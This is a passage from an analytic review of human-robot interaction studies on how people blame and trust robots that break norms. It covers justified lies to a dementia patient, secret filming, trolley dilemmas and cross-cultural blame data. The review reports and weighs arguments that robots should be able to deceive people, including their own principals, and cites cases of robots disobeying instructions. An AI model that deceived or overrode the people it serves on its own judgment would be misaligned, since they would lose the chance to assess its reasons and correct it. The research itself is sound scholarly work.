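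The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and it does not describe the scenarios or the wording of the robot's statements. The size matters because large experiments can detect very small differences. With 600 people in each of two groups, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a difference of only 4 points, which would support the theory but would be unlikely to affect whether a family keeps its robot.

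The three experiments should count as one body of evidence. Malle and Phillips also wrote a manuscript on the same question in 2023. Brown University's list of Malle's publications includes the 2025 article in *Scientific Reports* but not the manuscript. The manuscript and the article may share participants, so adding their samples together could count some people twice.

### How researchers build a norm-conflict scenario

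The results of such experiments depend heavily on the story that participants read. The deception study by Rosero and colleagues, which Phillips and Malle also worked on, shows how researchers write and test these stories.

The team chose settings where robots are already starting to work: medical care, private homes and shops. They wanted the scenarios to be easy to read and realistic enough for participants to imagine them happening. They tested drafts on 405 people and used the feedback to revise them.

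Maria's story was one of three. In another, a guest called Alex stays in a holiday rental in an area with a recent string of robberies. A robot housekeeper records video while it cleans, without Alex's knowledge. In the third, a robot in a home goods store helps a worker called Anita carry a couch. The robot says it will be sore tomorrow, although it cannot feel anything. Anita tells it to stop and asks someone else for help.

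The team planned for 130 participants per story, which by their calculation was enough to detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, and then added 30% in case some answers were unusable. They recruited 507 people online and kept 498. Each person read one story and rated the robot. The questionnaire also had safeguards against misleading data:

- Two opening questions screened out automated respondents. One asked for the day before Wednesday, and the other told participants to leave a text box empty.
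- An open question asked which behaviour participants had in mind when they gave their ratings. Someone who disapproved of the housekeeper because it cleaned while a guest was in the house would have been rating the wrong thing.
- Another open question asked, "How would you justify what the robot did?" The team hoped that the answers would reveal which superseding norms people saw in the story.

The answers to that last question could help an experimenter write a robot's justification. If many readers of Maria's story mention her distress, a justification that cites it appeals to a norm that people already connect with the case. An experimenter who guessed at the relevant norm might have the robot cite one that nobody finds relevant, and would then underestimate the effect of justifications.

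A story that works well for studying deception can be a poor test of justifications if readers already know the robot's reason before the robot gives it. Readers of Maria's story know that the truth may bring back painful memories, so they would learn little if the robot cited her pain. In Alex's story, readers can only guess from the robberies why the housekeeper is recording, so they would learn something important if it explained that it was protecting guests from burglars. Justifications might then seem to work better for secret recording than for kind lies, only because Maria's story had already given the reason away. Experimenters can avoid this by leaving the reason out of every story and letting only the robot supply it.

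The story should also rule out easy alternatives, or readers may blame the robot for not taking one. Alex's story does not explain why the robot could not have told him about the camera. Even if the robot defended the recording, readers could still object that it could have told Alex and still protected the house.

Even single words can matter. In Maria's story, the robot "knows" that Steven is dead, which describes it as having a mind. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* examined descriptions of this kind. When the vignettes contained them, participants held a robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. The pattern reversed when the experimenters removed the mental descriptions and clarified the question about responsibility. Participants then gave more praise, and saw more intention, when the consequences were good.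 Because the experimenters made both changes together, removing the mental descriptions may not account for the whole reversal. Still, if an experimenter writes "it wanted to protect her" in one condition and "its program selected this reply" in another, the conditions differ in whether they describe the robot as having a mind, as well as in the robot's reason.

### Blaming the act while trusting the robot

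Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame the robot for the specific violation while appreciating its general competence to make trustworthy decisions. This would explain how a justification can restore trust among people who still think the robot did wrong. The conclusion fits the distinction between judging one past act and predicting many future ones, but the main findings alone do not establish it.

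The justifications lowered disapproval and raised perceived trustworthiness, but both changes would also appear if participants simply liked the robot more and rated it better on everything. Evidence that blame and trust are separate judgments would have to show one changing while the other barely changed, for instance if a justification restored trust among people who blamed the robot almost as much as before. The finding about moral disagreement comes closest to this, because people who would have chosen differently still came to see the robot as more trustworthy.

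Averages can also mislead here, since the conclusion is about what individuals think. If 50 participants give the robot 80 out of 100 for blame and 20 for trust, and another 50 give it 20 for blame and 80 for trust, both averages are 50. The averages would be the same if all 100 participants gave the robot 50 on both scales, but in the first case each participant gives a high rating for only one of the two. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to look at each person's pair of ratings. Measuring trust beforehand would also help, since a robot can regain some trust and still be trusted much less than before the violation.

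People may trust a robot to perform well without trusting it morally, and the two kinds of trust respond to different failures. In a laboratory study of people working with a robot, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf's *Would You Trust Me Now?* found that violations of integrity reduced moral trust more, while failures of competence affected trust in the robot's performance. A justified lie is a competent act that breaks a norm of honesty, so the trust it puts at risk is probably moral trust. The justification would have to repair that trust before we could say that people trust the robot's moral decisions. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), when a robot partner explained its risky route as a deliberate choice, only its perceived ability recovered.

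People can trust a machine's information but doubt its moral judgment. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants received advice from an artificial adviser. One thought the adviser probably had decent information behind its suggestion but did "not completely trust the moral reasoning of the AI system." Others treated it as a source of intelligence and made the moral decision themselves. These participants were judging advice rather than deciding whether to forgive a violation. But a daughter with the same attitude could rate the robot as competent for correctly predicting her mother's reaction, and still not want it to decide when her mother hears the truth.

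If Phillips and Malle are right, blame and trust should also lead to different actions. A daughter who blames the robot for the lie but trusts its decisions might tell it never to lie about Steven again and leave everything else to it. If she only had a better general impression of the robot, she would have no particular reason to give it that instruction. Ratings after a single event cannot show which she would do, but researchers could find out by letting participants change the robot's rules or take tasks away from it.

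### Whether any moral language would do

People rate a robot better when it justifies a norm violation than when it merely explains it. A general preference for robots that account for themselves can't explain this, because both robots do that. But a justification, unlike a mere explanation, both defends the act and uses the language of norms and values, and either could be responsible for the better ratings. Perhaps people warm to any robot that speaks fluently about right and wrong, whatever it says.

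To separate the two readings, an experiment needs a control reply that uses equally fluent moral language but does not defend the act. In Maria's case, an experimenter could compare four replies to the daughter's question. The predictions in the table follow from the two readings and are not results.

| What the robot replies | Ratings if the reason matters | Ratings if moral language is enough |
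|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Baseline | Baseline |
| "I predicted that this answer would stop her asking." | About the same, or worse | About the same |
| "I care about doing what is right, and a carer should treat every patient fairly." | About the same | Much better |
| "News of his death would have hurt her again, and a carer should not cause a patient needless pain." | Much better | Much better |

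The reply about fairness tests which of the two readings is right. It names a norm that nearly everyone accepts but that has nothing to do with why the robot lied. The experimenter would need to match it to the real justification in length, tone and number of moral words. The experimenter should also ask participants whether the reply answered the daughter's question, because some may see an unintended connection with fairness.

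A stricter test keeps the robot's words the same and changes the facts. Maria weeps whenever she hears that Steven is dead in one version of the story, and takes the news calmly each time in the other. The justification about needless pain fits the first version but is false in the second. People may well judge the lie differently in the two versions even without a justification, so each version also needs a group that hears none. The experimenter can then compare how much the justification improves people's judgments of the robot in each version. If it helps just as much when Maria is calm, its effect doesn't depend on its being true, and a robot could win trust with false reasons.

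A justification might also help by supplying facts. When the robot mentions Maria's pain, the daughter may learn that the subject upsets her mother. The experimenter could have the narrator give another group of readers the same information while the robot stays silent. On the path model, blame should fall in that group too if readers infer that the robot acted because of Maria's pain. Trust might still rise more when the robot gives the reason itself, because the daughter has some evidence that it took her mother's pain into account.

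Existing studies give some reason to doubt that moral language alone is enough to change blame or trust. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* tested five ways for a robot to explain morally ambiguous behaviour: that it was advancing itself, advancing others, or doing what is good, logical or normal. When participants watched the robot on video, the choice of explanation made no significant difference to their judgments. When the robot was in the room, the effects were still small. Participants held it less responsible when it called its behaviour normal, but only for behaviour to do with liberty and oppression. The explanation had no significant effect on trust, although participants preferred to keep further away from the robot when they explained its behaviour differently from how it did.

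If moral vocabulary had a strong effect of its own, the appeal to what is good should have raised the robot's ratings more than the appeal to what is logical. It is harder to draw a conclusion about fluent speech in general, because comparing the five explanations would not reveal a benefit they all shared equally. The study is also an imperfect comparison with the justification experiments, since "it was the good thing to do" claims moral approval without naming a norm that could outweigh the one the robot broke.

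People do seem to consider whether a robot's reason makes sense. Vonasch, a psychologist, studies why people become suspicious of offers that are too generous. In the standard version of the experiment, a person or robot offers a participant a cookie and two dollars, explaining that they have been eating cookies with friends. Participants found this explanation implausible from a robot but not from a person. The implausibility made them suspect hidden costs, trust the robot less and accept the offer less often. Fluency cannot explain the difference, because the robot and the person gave the same reason. But the robot broke no norm and used no moral language, and it is easier to see that a robot does not eat cookies than to judge whether sparing Maria pain was worth a lie.

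## Which reasons people accept when a robot deceives or breaks everyday rules

A robot's justification can reduce blame only if people accept the reason it gives. Studies of deception and everyday rule-breaking give some idea of which reasons they accept, though in nearly all of these studies participants judge a story about a robot rather than a robot that has just deceived them.

### A kind lie, a hidden camera and a sore robot

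Rosero and colleagues based their three stories on a classification by the philosopher John Danaher. A robot can deceive people about the outside world, as when Maria's robot says Steven will be home soon. It can hide an ability, as when the housekeeper films Alex without telling him. It can also pretend to have an inner state, as when the shop robot tells Anita it will be sore tomorrow.

| | Lie to Maria | Secret filming of Alex | Feigned soreness |
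|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 169 | 161 | 166 |
| Mean approval (−100 to +100) | 22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Mean deceptiveness (0 to 100) | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| "Is this deceptive?" Yes / no / not sure | 93 / 38 / 38 | 117 / 12 / 32 | 92 / 36 / 38 |
| Gave one of the common reasons | 98 | 38 | 45 |
| Said the act could not be justified | 10 | 58 | 38 |

The groups add up to 496, two fewer than the 498 people in the sample.

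Participants found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the feigned soreness, but their approval of the lie was 62 points higher on average. Most of them saw that the robot had broken the norm of honesty, but on average they still thought it was right to do so. The standard deviation for approval of the lie was 59.4, too wide a spread for everyone to have approved.

The number of unsure participants was almost the same in all three groups. The team had expected more people to be unsure about the robot's display of soreness than about the other two acts, because ethicists disagree over whether a robot's display of feeling is deceptive.

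When the team asked how participants would justify the lie to Maria, 64 mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing her feelings. These reasons are hard to tell apart because both can mean protecting her from distress. One answer said that the news could make Maria "spiral and mentally breakdown", and the team counted it as sparing her feelings. Another said that she would become upset, and the team counted it as preventing harm.

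To explain the secret filming, 23 participants mentioned robberies or safety, and 15 suggested the owner wanted to check the robot's cleaning. To explain the robot's claim that it was sore, 44 said it was trying to bond with its co-workers, and one mentioned the research project that had put it in the shop. The counts are more reliable than the article's percentages, some of which don't match them. For example, the article gives 15 out of 38 as 28.6%, but it is 39.5%.

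The question asked for a justification, so participants could offer a reason without accepting it. Someone appalled by the filming could still answer that it might catch a burglar. The number who said the act could not be justified is more informative, because they had to reject the question's premise. Only 10 people did this for the lie to Maria, compared with 58 for the filming and 38 for the soreness.

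Other participants explained the robot's act without justifying it, writing that the robot was only following its programming or was unable to deceive anyone. They gave 14 such answers about Maria's robot, 25 about the housekeeper and 46 about the shop robot.

### Who the deception serves

Participants also said whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive. In Maria's story 132 people named nobody else, and in Anita's story 123 people named nobody else. In Alex's story only 32 named nobody else, while 111 said the owner or manager of the house had been deceptive.

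If the owner ordered the filming, the robot housekeeper was following instructions when it broke a norm that protects guests. Rosero and colleagues suggest that people see a robot in this position as a "vessel" for another person's deception. A justification from the robot might then achieve little, because the guest wants an answer from the owner.

Rosero and colleagues compare the story with a real case. While iRobot was testing software for its J7 robot vacuum, the machines took pictures of people at home, including someone on the toilet. Contractors labelled the pictures for use as training data, and some of the images ended up in social media groups. iRobot said the people pictured had agreed to the recording. Rosero and colleagues doubt that a long user agreement makes such recording acceptable to the people who sign it.

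It would be a mistake to conclude that people mind hidden abilities more than lies. The team used only one story for each type of deception, and the stories differ in other ways that could affect approval:

- The housekeeper violates Alex's privacy as well as deceiving him. He might object to the filming even if he knew about it.
- Maria's illness prevents her from remembering the truth for long. Alex and Anita could both have understood and remembered an honest answer.
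- The shop robot's false complaint makes extra work for one of Anita's colleagues.

An experiment could separate the effect of motive from that of the type of deception by swapping the motives. Maria's robot could conceal that it monitors her heart rate because she finds medical equipment frightening. A robot at the holiday house could lie to Alex that a delivery is on its way, so that he stays in and the owner doesn't have to come and collect it. If people approved of the concealment and condemned the lie, the motive would matter more than the type of deception.

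### The argument for robots that can lie

Will Bridewell, a computer scientist, and Alistair Isaac, a philosopher, argue that robots must be able to deceive to take part in ordinary social life. In *Reasoning About Deceit*, they start from the standing norms of conversation, which include being truthful, polite, brief and relevant. These norms can conflict. For example, when a friend with a poor voice asks whether he is a great singer, no answer is both truthful and polite. They propose that a machine could represent the norms as ranked goals and look for the reply that satisfies as many as possible.

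Isaac and Bridewell (2014), in *Mindreading Deception in Dialog*, treat truthfulness as a goal that people assume everyone has by default, but that any other goal can override. Deception in their full sense occurs when a speaker ranks a further goal, called an ulterior motive, above standing norms such as truthfulness. The motive need not be secret or selfish. Deception also does not require a false statement. A car dealer who truthfully praises a car's wheels to distract a buyer from its engine is deceiving the buyer, because he wants to make the sale more than he wants to inform.

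In an interview with Gizmodo about their 2017 book chapter on the subject, Isaac gave the example of a murderer who asks a robot where his intended victim is. The robot could lie and send the murderer in the wrong direction, because preventing a death is the superseding norm. If it were unable to lie, it could at best stay silent, which may not help the victim much.

Most of Isaac and Bridewell's examples are less dramatic. People show an interest in a colleague's favourite team, for instance, and the goodwill they express matters more than whether the interest is sincere. Bridewell expects robots to work closely with people as guides, nurses and teammates, and Isaac thinks people will find robots easier to work with if the robots can lie in these ways.

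An ulterior motive is a much broader idea than a superseding norm because it can be any goal. The robot that spares Maria and the dealer who wants to sell a car both rank something above being truthful, but they differ in whether the community would accept what they ranked higher. A designer who enables a robot to tell kind lies therefore also enables it to tell profitable ones, and has to rely on the robot's ranking to prevent them.

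One of Bridewell's examples shows how hard it can be to tell whether a deception serves the deceiver or someone else. An engineer in *Star Trek* triples his estimates of how long a job will take. This protects his captain's plans from unexpected delays, but it also makes the engineer look brilliant when he finishes early. If a household robot did the same, its owner would have trouble telling who the extra time was meant to benefit.

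### The listener's chance to judge the reason

A serious objection to this argument is that deception takes away the listener's chance to judge the reason for it, because a lie works only while the listener believes it. The robot can justify its lie to Maria's daughter, but it can't tell Maria, who has the most at stake, that it lied to spare her pain without causing that pain.

The Gizmodo interviewer raised a related worry about machines that give people false beliefs. Bridewell replied that nobody is forced to believe what they are told. People consider the source, context and content before they accept a statement, and they can do the same with a robot.

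This reply addresses whether listeners can doubt a statement, but the objection is about whether they can assess the reason for a lie. Maria could perhaps doubt that Steven will be home soon, but she cannot consider whether her peace of mind justified a lie, because she doesn't know that the robot told her one. The reply also assumes that listeners can check what they hear, and Maria has lost much of that ability to her illness.

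The objection has little force in the case of the murderer, who has no claim to an honest answer. It is much stronger when a robot deceives its own principal. A handler can argue with a guide robot that openly refuses to cross a road. But if the robot falsely says the road is closed, the handler takes another route without knowing there was a decision to dispute, even if the robot misjudged the danger.

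Some of this can be put right if the robot answers to somebody else, as Maria's robot does when her daughter asks about the lie. Someone in the early stages of dementia could also decide in advance whether she would want to hear comforting lies later. If she agreed, the lie would be an exception she had granted, and she would have judged the reason for it while she was still able to.

### Blame for robots in everyday dilemmas

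In *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, Wächter and Lindner (2018) asked 30 students in Germany to judge robots in four dilemmas. Immanuel, a 3D-printed robot head, told them the stories and said it wanted their opinion about some of its colleagues. An experimenter sitting behind the students secretly controlled what it said.

1. A care robot wants an elderly man, Mr Smith, to exercise and eat healthily for the sake of his weak heart. Nothing has worked so far. It could tell him, falsely, that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails.
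2. A childminding robot looks after a ten-year-old who wants to watch a film rated for twelve and over. All the other children have seen it, but the child's parent has explicitly forbidden it.
3. A shopping robot has orders to put its owner's change in a donation box for an orphanage. The cashier gives it ten euros too much and will have to make up the loss himself. The robot could return the ten euros or donate them.
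4. A robot in a coal mine can divert a runaway train so that it kills one miner instead of four.

For each story, the students first said what the robot should do. Immanuel then told them what the robot had done, and they rated how much blame it deserved. Each student heard about two robots that took the action in question and two that did not, so each median in the table comes from only about 15 people.

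| Dilemma | Students who preferred each option | Median blame |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Smith | Lie 16, don't lie 14 | Lie 35, don't lie 10 |
| Film | Allow 2, forbid 28 | Allow 80, forbid 0 |
| Change | Donate 3, return 27 | Donate 70, return 0 |
| Train | Divert 24, don't divert 6 | Divert 30, don't divert 50 |

The differences in blame were statistically significant for the film and the change, but not for the train. The difference for Mr Smith was not significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

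The robot that allowed the film received more blame than any other. It had disobeyed its principal to please a child, and the students did not accept that as a reason. In nine arguments they said that one should follow instructions, and in five they appealed to the age rating. In none did they mention how happy the film would make the child. In two they suggested contacting the parent, which might have let the robot please the child without disobeying anyone.

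The students were just as firm about the ten euros. Their most common argument was that keeping the money would harm the cashier, and seven of their arguments were that the orphanage would still get three euros. They also blamed the robot despite its orders, although a very literal reading of "always donate the change" might have covered the extra money.

Students were divided over the robot's lie to Mr Smith. They defended it as useful in nine arguments and as a white lie in six. They objected in seven arguments that Mr Smith was responsible for his own health, and in five that the lie would betray his trust. In another five, they said without prompting that the robot should look for a different way to motivate him.

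### Whether a utilitarian robot deserves the most blame

Wächter and Lindner used these ratings to compare three ways of programming a robot. A utilitarian robot chooses whatever produces the most good. A deontological robot follows fixed duties such as "do not lie". A value-based robot ranks broad values, such as tradition and benevolence, and acts on the higher-ranked one. The researchers decided what each robot would do in the four dilemmas and added up the median blame for those choices.

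The utilitarian robot came out worst, with 215 points of blame out of a possible 235:

35 (lie to Mr Smith) + 80 (allow the film) + 70 (donate the money) + 30 (divert the train) = 215

The deontological robot got 60 points. The value-based robot got 40 or 65, depending on how it settled the two dilemmas where its values favoured neither option. Wächter and Lindner conclude that companion robots should probably follow rules or values instead of calculating consequences. They point out that the utilitarian robot does worst in everyday situations. Its score supports this, since 150 of its 215 points come from the film and the change.

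However, no student rated a "utilitarian robot", and its score depends on what the researchers assumed it would do. They acknowledge that a utilitarian might not care who gets the ten euros, since the sum is the same either way. A utilitarian could also forbid the film, because parents will stop using a childminding robot they cannot rely on. A robot that returned the money and forbade the film would score 35 + 0 + 0 + 30 = 65, about the same as the other two.

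The value-based robot also had an advantage, because Wächter and Lindner ranked its values using the students' blame ratings and then scored it against the same ratings. A fair test would use new dilemmas. Their results are better evidence about particular reasons than about whole ethical theories. The students did not think that a child's enjoyment excused disobeying a parent, or that a gift to charity excused taking a cashier's money.

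### What the public and ethics experts think about encouraging lies

Robots may also have to choose between honesty and encouragement. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) surveyed 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts about two such situations. In one, an older adult becomes frustrated while learning to sort pills, and deception might keep them at it. In the other, a child is losing at Connect Four, and the opponent could play badly on purpose or let the child cheat.

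The researchers varied how serious the situation was. In the mild version, the adult and the child had each made one mistake. In the serious version, the adult had got half of the pills wrong and the child had lost five games in a row.

In the serious version, members of the public were much less willing to accept deception about the pills than about the game (p < .0001). In the mild version, the difference was not quite significant (p = .055). False encouragement may be harmless to a child who keeps losing a game, but someone falsely told that they are sorting their pills well may take the wrong ones.

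The experts appeared to agree, but the researchers had asked them to apply formal theories rather than give their own opinions. These theories included utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and the ethics of care, which emphasises relationships and the needs of dependent people. In the serious version, the experts' judgments about the pills were significantly stricter under four of the five theories, all except social justice theory. Their answers show how they interpret the theories, but not whether they would accept the deception themselves.

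The differences between theories also depend on very few people, because the statistical test counts only respondents who accept deception in one situation and reject it in the other. In the mild version, the result was significant for the ethics of care (p = .031) but not for Kantian ethics (p = .063). A p-value of .031 results when six experts change their answer between the two situations, all in the same direction, and .063 results when five do. A single expert could therefore account for the difference.

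*From HHI to HRI*, by Borenstein, Melo Cruz and colleagues, calls it largely an open question whether these answers also apply to robots. The project had so far asked about people who deceive other people. Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues later ran three online surveys, with 246 usable responses in total, and in two of them the possible deceiver was a robot. Their paper, *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, reports that the level of risk and the age of the person deceived both affected whether people found deception acceptable.

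In Melo Cruz and colleagues' new high-risk story, a swimming teacher promises to catch a child who jumps into the deep end, with no intention of doing so. This differs from the pill-sorting story in much more than the learner's age, since the child discovers the deception immediately. They warn that even trivial details, such as the word "game" appearing only in the low-risk stories, could have influenced the answers.

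### Reasons that succeed and reasons that fail

People most readily accept preventing harm and sparing someone distress as reasons. These reasons dominate the answers about Maria, and the most common argument about Mr Smith was that the lie would be useful to him. But neither is always enough. Sparing someone frustration seems a poor reason for a lie that hides a danger from them, such as false praise for badly sorted pills. Protecting someone's health is a disputed reason when that person can decide for himself, as Mr Smith can. The risk of burglary did little to justify the housekeeper robot's secret camera, perhaps because the robot could have protected the house without keeping the camera secret.

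People more clearly rejected several other reasons. Few thought that a child's enjoyment justified disobeying a parent or that a larger donation justified keeping a cashier's money. Checking the quality of the cleaning did not make secret filming acceptable. The wish to bond with co-workers was somewhat more persuasive, since 44 people offered it as a justification for the shop robot pretending to be sore, but on average participants still disapproved of the pretence.

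One possible explanation is that people accept a violation more easily when the person it harms also benefits from it. Maria doesn't get an honest answer, but she is spared fresh grief. By contrast, Alex loses his privacy for the owner's benefit, the cashier has to cover the ten euros for the orphanage, and one of Anita's colleagues has to carry a couch. The explanation doesn't cover every case. Most of the students wanted the robot in the mine to sacrifice one miner to save four, and they blamed the childminding robot heavily even though the film would only weaken the parent's authority.

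None of these studies changed who benefits while keeping the rest of the story the same. An experimenter could do this with the housekeeper by having it secretly film Alex in both versions. In one version, the recordings would go to the owner. In the other, they would go only to Alex, and only if someone broke in.

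## How judgments of robots differ from judgments of people

Rosero and colleagues asked people about a robot that lied to Maria, but not about a human nurse who told her the same lie. To find out whether people judge robots by different standards, an experimenter has to give two groups the same story and change only whether a robot or a person acts. Many of these experiments use stories in which someone is going to die.

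### The sacrifice dilemma as a norm conflict

The usual story is a version of the coal-mine dilemma that Wächter and Lindner gave their students. A train carrying four miners loses its brakes while either a repairman or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is at the rail switches. The repairman or robot can let the train crash, which will kill all four, or divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner.

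Diverting the train violates the norm against killing, and leaving it alone violates the duty to save people in danger. The story has no third option, so this is a norm conflict in the strict sense, though Maria's case may not be. The sacrifice is a justified norm violation if the duty to save the four overrides the norm against killing, but people disagree about whether it does. Nobody in the mine gives an instruction, so the conflict is between two general norms.

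Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) made the first comparison of this kind in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, using two online experiments with 316 participants. They asked whether it was permissible for a robot or a human to sacrifice one person for the good of many, whether the agent's decision was wrong, and how much blame the agent deserved. Participants expected robots more strongly than humans to make the sacrifice, and blamed robots more for not making it. They generally thought a human was permitted to make the sacrifice, but still blamed a human more for making it than for doing nothing.

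The evidence that people judge robots differently is stronger for blame than for permissibility. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) reanalysed the answers of 127 people from the first of the two experiments. Among those who read about the robot, 73.5% called the sacrifice permissible, compared with 65.4% of those who read about the repairman. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size (p = .36), and later American replications found no difference. The difference in wrongness also faded. In a 2016 follow-up, *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz report that their recent studies had usually shown little or no sign of it. People were reluctant to call either decision wrong, partly because the story gives reasons for both.

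### Blame for acting and for holding back

In the experiments below, each participant read about one agent and one decision, then used a slider to rate the agent's blame from none to the most possible. In some versions, the agent stops the train by opening a chute, which drops a heavy load onto the track and kills a worker.

| Experiment | Human acts | Human holds back | Robot acts | Robot holds back |
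|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, first experiment, drawing of a mechanical robot | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third experiment, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third experiment, drawing of a mechanical robot | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, first experiment, Japan | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, second experiment, Japan and US together | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

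In both experiments by Komatsu and colleagues, people blamed the robot more for acting than for holding back, just as they did the human. The difference was that they blamed the robot more than the human for holding back. The common summary that people blame humans more for acting and robots more for holding back therefore fits only some of the results.

In the first three rows of the table, the human receives much more blame than the robot for acting, but in the last two they receive about the same. This may be partly due to how the researchers handled participants who refused to blame a machine. In the first experiment by Malle and Scheutz, 35.5% of participants said that an artificial agent was not a proper target of blame, and many of them gave it a blame rating of zero. The averages in the table include these participants, whereas Komatsu and colleagues excluded such people. If everyone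 who objected had chosen zero, the remaining participants would have given the mechanical robot an average of about 37 for acting and 49 for holding back. The robot would then differ from the human mainly in blame for holding back, as in the later experiments. This is a rough estimate, because not everyone who objected chose zero.

People judge robots and humans only slightly differently. Komatsu and colleagues cite a series of American studies with more than 3,000 participants, in which the average effect size was 0.25. Robots and humans received different amounts of blame only when they refrained from acting.

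The 2016 experiments also suggest that people can blame an agent and still trust it. Malle and Scheutz asked participants how much they would trust the agent, how comfortable they would feel relying on it, how intelligent it was and how much its co-workers liked it. In the first experiment, participants blamed the repairman more when he diverted the train than when he left it alone, but they also rated him as more intelligent and trustworthy. A better general impression of him could not explain both results, because it should have reduced blame as well. Phillips and Malle drew a similar conclusion about robots that justify a violation.

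### Mechanical and humanoid robots

Participants who read about a "state-of-the-art repair robot" have to imagine what it looks like, so Malle and Scheutz illustrated the story with drawings of a repairman, a humanoid robot, a mechanical robot or a stationary AI system. The text about the two robots was identical.

In the first experiment, which had 633 participants, blame seemed to depend on how the robot was drawn. People blamed the mechanical robot 7.4 points more for not acting than for acting, but they blamed the humanoid robot 10.3 points less for not acting, much as they did the repairman. Malle and Scheutz suggest that the mechanical drawing makes people think of a rational machine that is hardly affected by guilt or reputation, so they find it more acceptable for such a machine to sacrifice one life to save four.

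The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Judgments of the mechanical robot differed significantly from judgments of the human, and those of the humanoid robot did not, but the two robots did not differ significantly from each other (p = .11). A second experiment with 941 people did not replicate the pattern, and participants blamed every kind of agent more for acting than for not acting. In the third experiment, with 423 people, the mechanical robot again differed from the human in the expected direction, but the result was not significant in the version with drawings (p = .08). For the version without drawings, the paper reports p = .031, but its test statistic corresponds to about .06 on the usual two-sided test.

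Human likeness also does not easily explain how people judged the AI system. It looked the least human of the four, yet people blamed it in much the same pattern as they blamed the repairman. Malle and Scheutz suspect that people have no clear picture of what an "AI" is and so do not know how to evaluate its decision.

A small change in wording had a clearer effect than the drawings. The neutral version of the story said the agent must decide whether to "switch the train onto the side rail". When another version said "direct the train toward the single miner", the difference between judgments of the mechanical robot and the human disappeared. Both phrases describe the same act, but the second draws attention to the person who will be killed.

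### Japan and the United States

Komatsu and colleagues expected culture to affect norms more than blame. Communities decide which norms apply to robots, but people across cultures seem to ask similar questions when they judge blame, such as whether an act was intentional and what the reasons for it were.

They first gave a translated version of the original story to 503 people in Japan. In this group, 64.7% called the sacrifice permissible for a robot and 54.8% for a human. They then ran the chute version in Japan and the United States at the same time. After they removed unusable answers and people who rejected robots as targets of moral judgment, 712 Japanese students and 422 Americans remained.

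| Called opening the chute permissible | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| For a robot | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| For a human | 39.7% | 56.8% |

Japanese participants were more willing to allow the robot to sacrifice a person than to allow the human to do so, while American participants made no such distinction. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted this from earlier research on relationships. People in Japan tend to keep the same relationships throughout their lives, which may make it harder for them to accept one person sacrificing another, whereas a robot has no such relationships to protect.

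The pattern of blame did not differ reliably between the countries. In both, people blamed the robot more than the human for not intervening, although the American result was not significant on its own. The effect size was 0.42 in Japan and 0.24 in the United States, where the sample was also about 40% smaller. The difference in blame between the robot and the human grew to almost 17 points in each country among people who had called the intervention permissible and then learned that the agent had not intervened. These people had the most reason to see not intervening as a violation. This comparison is not quite fair, because people already knew whether they were judging a robot when they answered the question about permissibility. In Japan, more people called the intervention permissible for the robot than for the human, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

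In the second experiment, 18.7% of Japanese participants who read about the robot rejected it as a target of moral judgment, compared with 25.1% of Americans. Those who rejected it gave reasons such as that a robot lacks a moral compass or only follows programs that people wrote. Japanese participants also trusted the robot more and credited it with more capacity for feeling, even though they more often pictured a machine-like robot. None of these impressions explained the differences in norms. The kind of robot people imagined was also unrelated to how much they blamed it, which is a further reason to doubt that appearance has a strong effect on blame.

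### Why people might blame a robot for holding back

Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to imagine a human's reasons than a robot's. Most people can imagine being unable to send a train towards a man they can see, so they understand the repairman's reluctance and blame him less, even though they may not think it was right. When a robot does nothing, they have more trouble thinking of a reason, so they focus on the four deaths it could have prevented.

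This explanation fits the path model, in which blame depends on the reasons people attribute to an agent. It also implies that a robot could reduce the difference in blame by giving a reason. If the robot said that it must never use one person's death to save others, people might blame it about as much as they blame a human for not intervening. If they still blamed it more, the lack of a reason could not fully explain the difference.

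Another possibility is that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) draws this conclusion from more than 80 randomized experiments. On this view, a robot that lets four people die has produced the worse result, and a good reason would help it less than it would help a human.

People want robots to consider more than the number of lives they can save. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, about an accident in which the agent has to rescue somebody. People judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident. They may still have been judging by outcomes, but if so, they must have considered who deserved to be saved as well as how many people survived.

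Other experiments have found no difference between judgments of humans and machines, or a difference in the opposite direction. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes an experiment in which participants judged an AI's intervention in the trolley dilemma less permissible and more blameworthy than a human's. They made no such distinction in the footbridge dilemma, where the agent has to push someone off a bridge to stop the train. Ratings of how moral or wrong the acts were did not depend on whether a human or an AI had acted.

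Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found in two studies that people blamed agents who had violated a norm more than agents who had followed it, and that this effect was no different for machines. In a third study, blaming one agent more led people to blame the other less, whichever of them was the machine. They conclude that people hold machines to the same moral standards as humans when they see the machines as autonomous. This may be compatible with the results from the mine. When an agent has clearly violated a norm, people may have little reason to treat a machine differently. In a dilemma, they first have to decide which norm should have taken priority, and their assumptions about robots could affect that decision.

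### Robot nurses and forced medication

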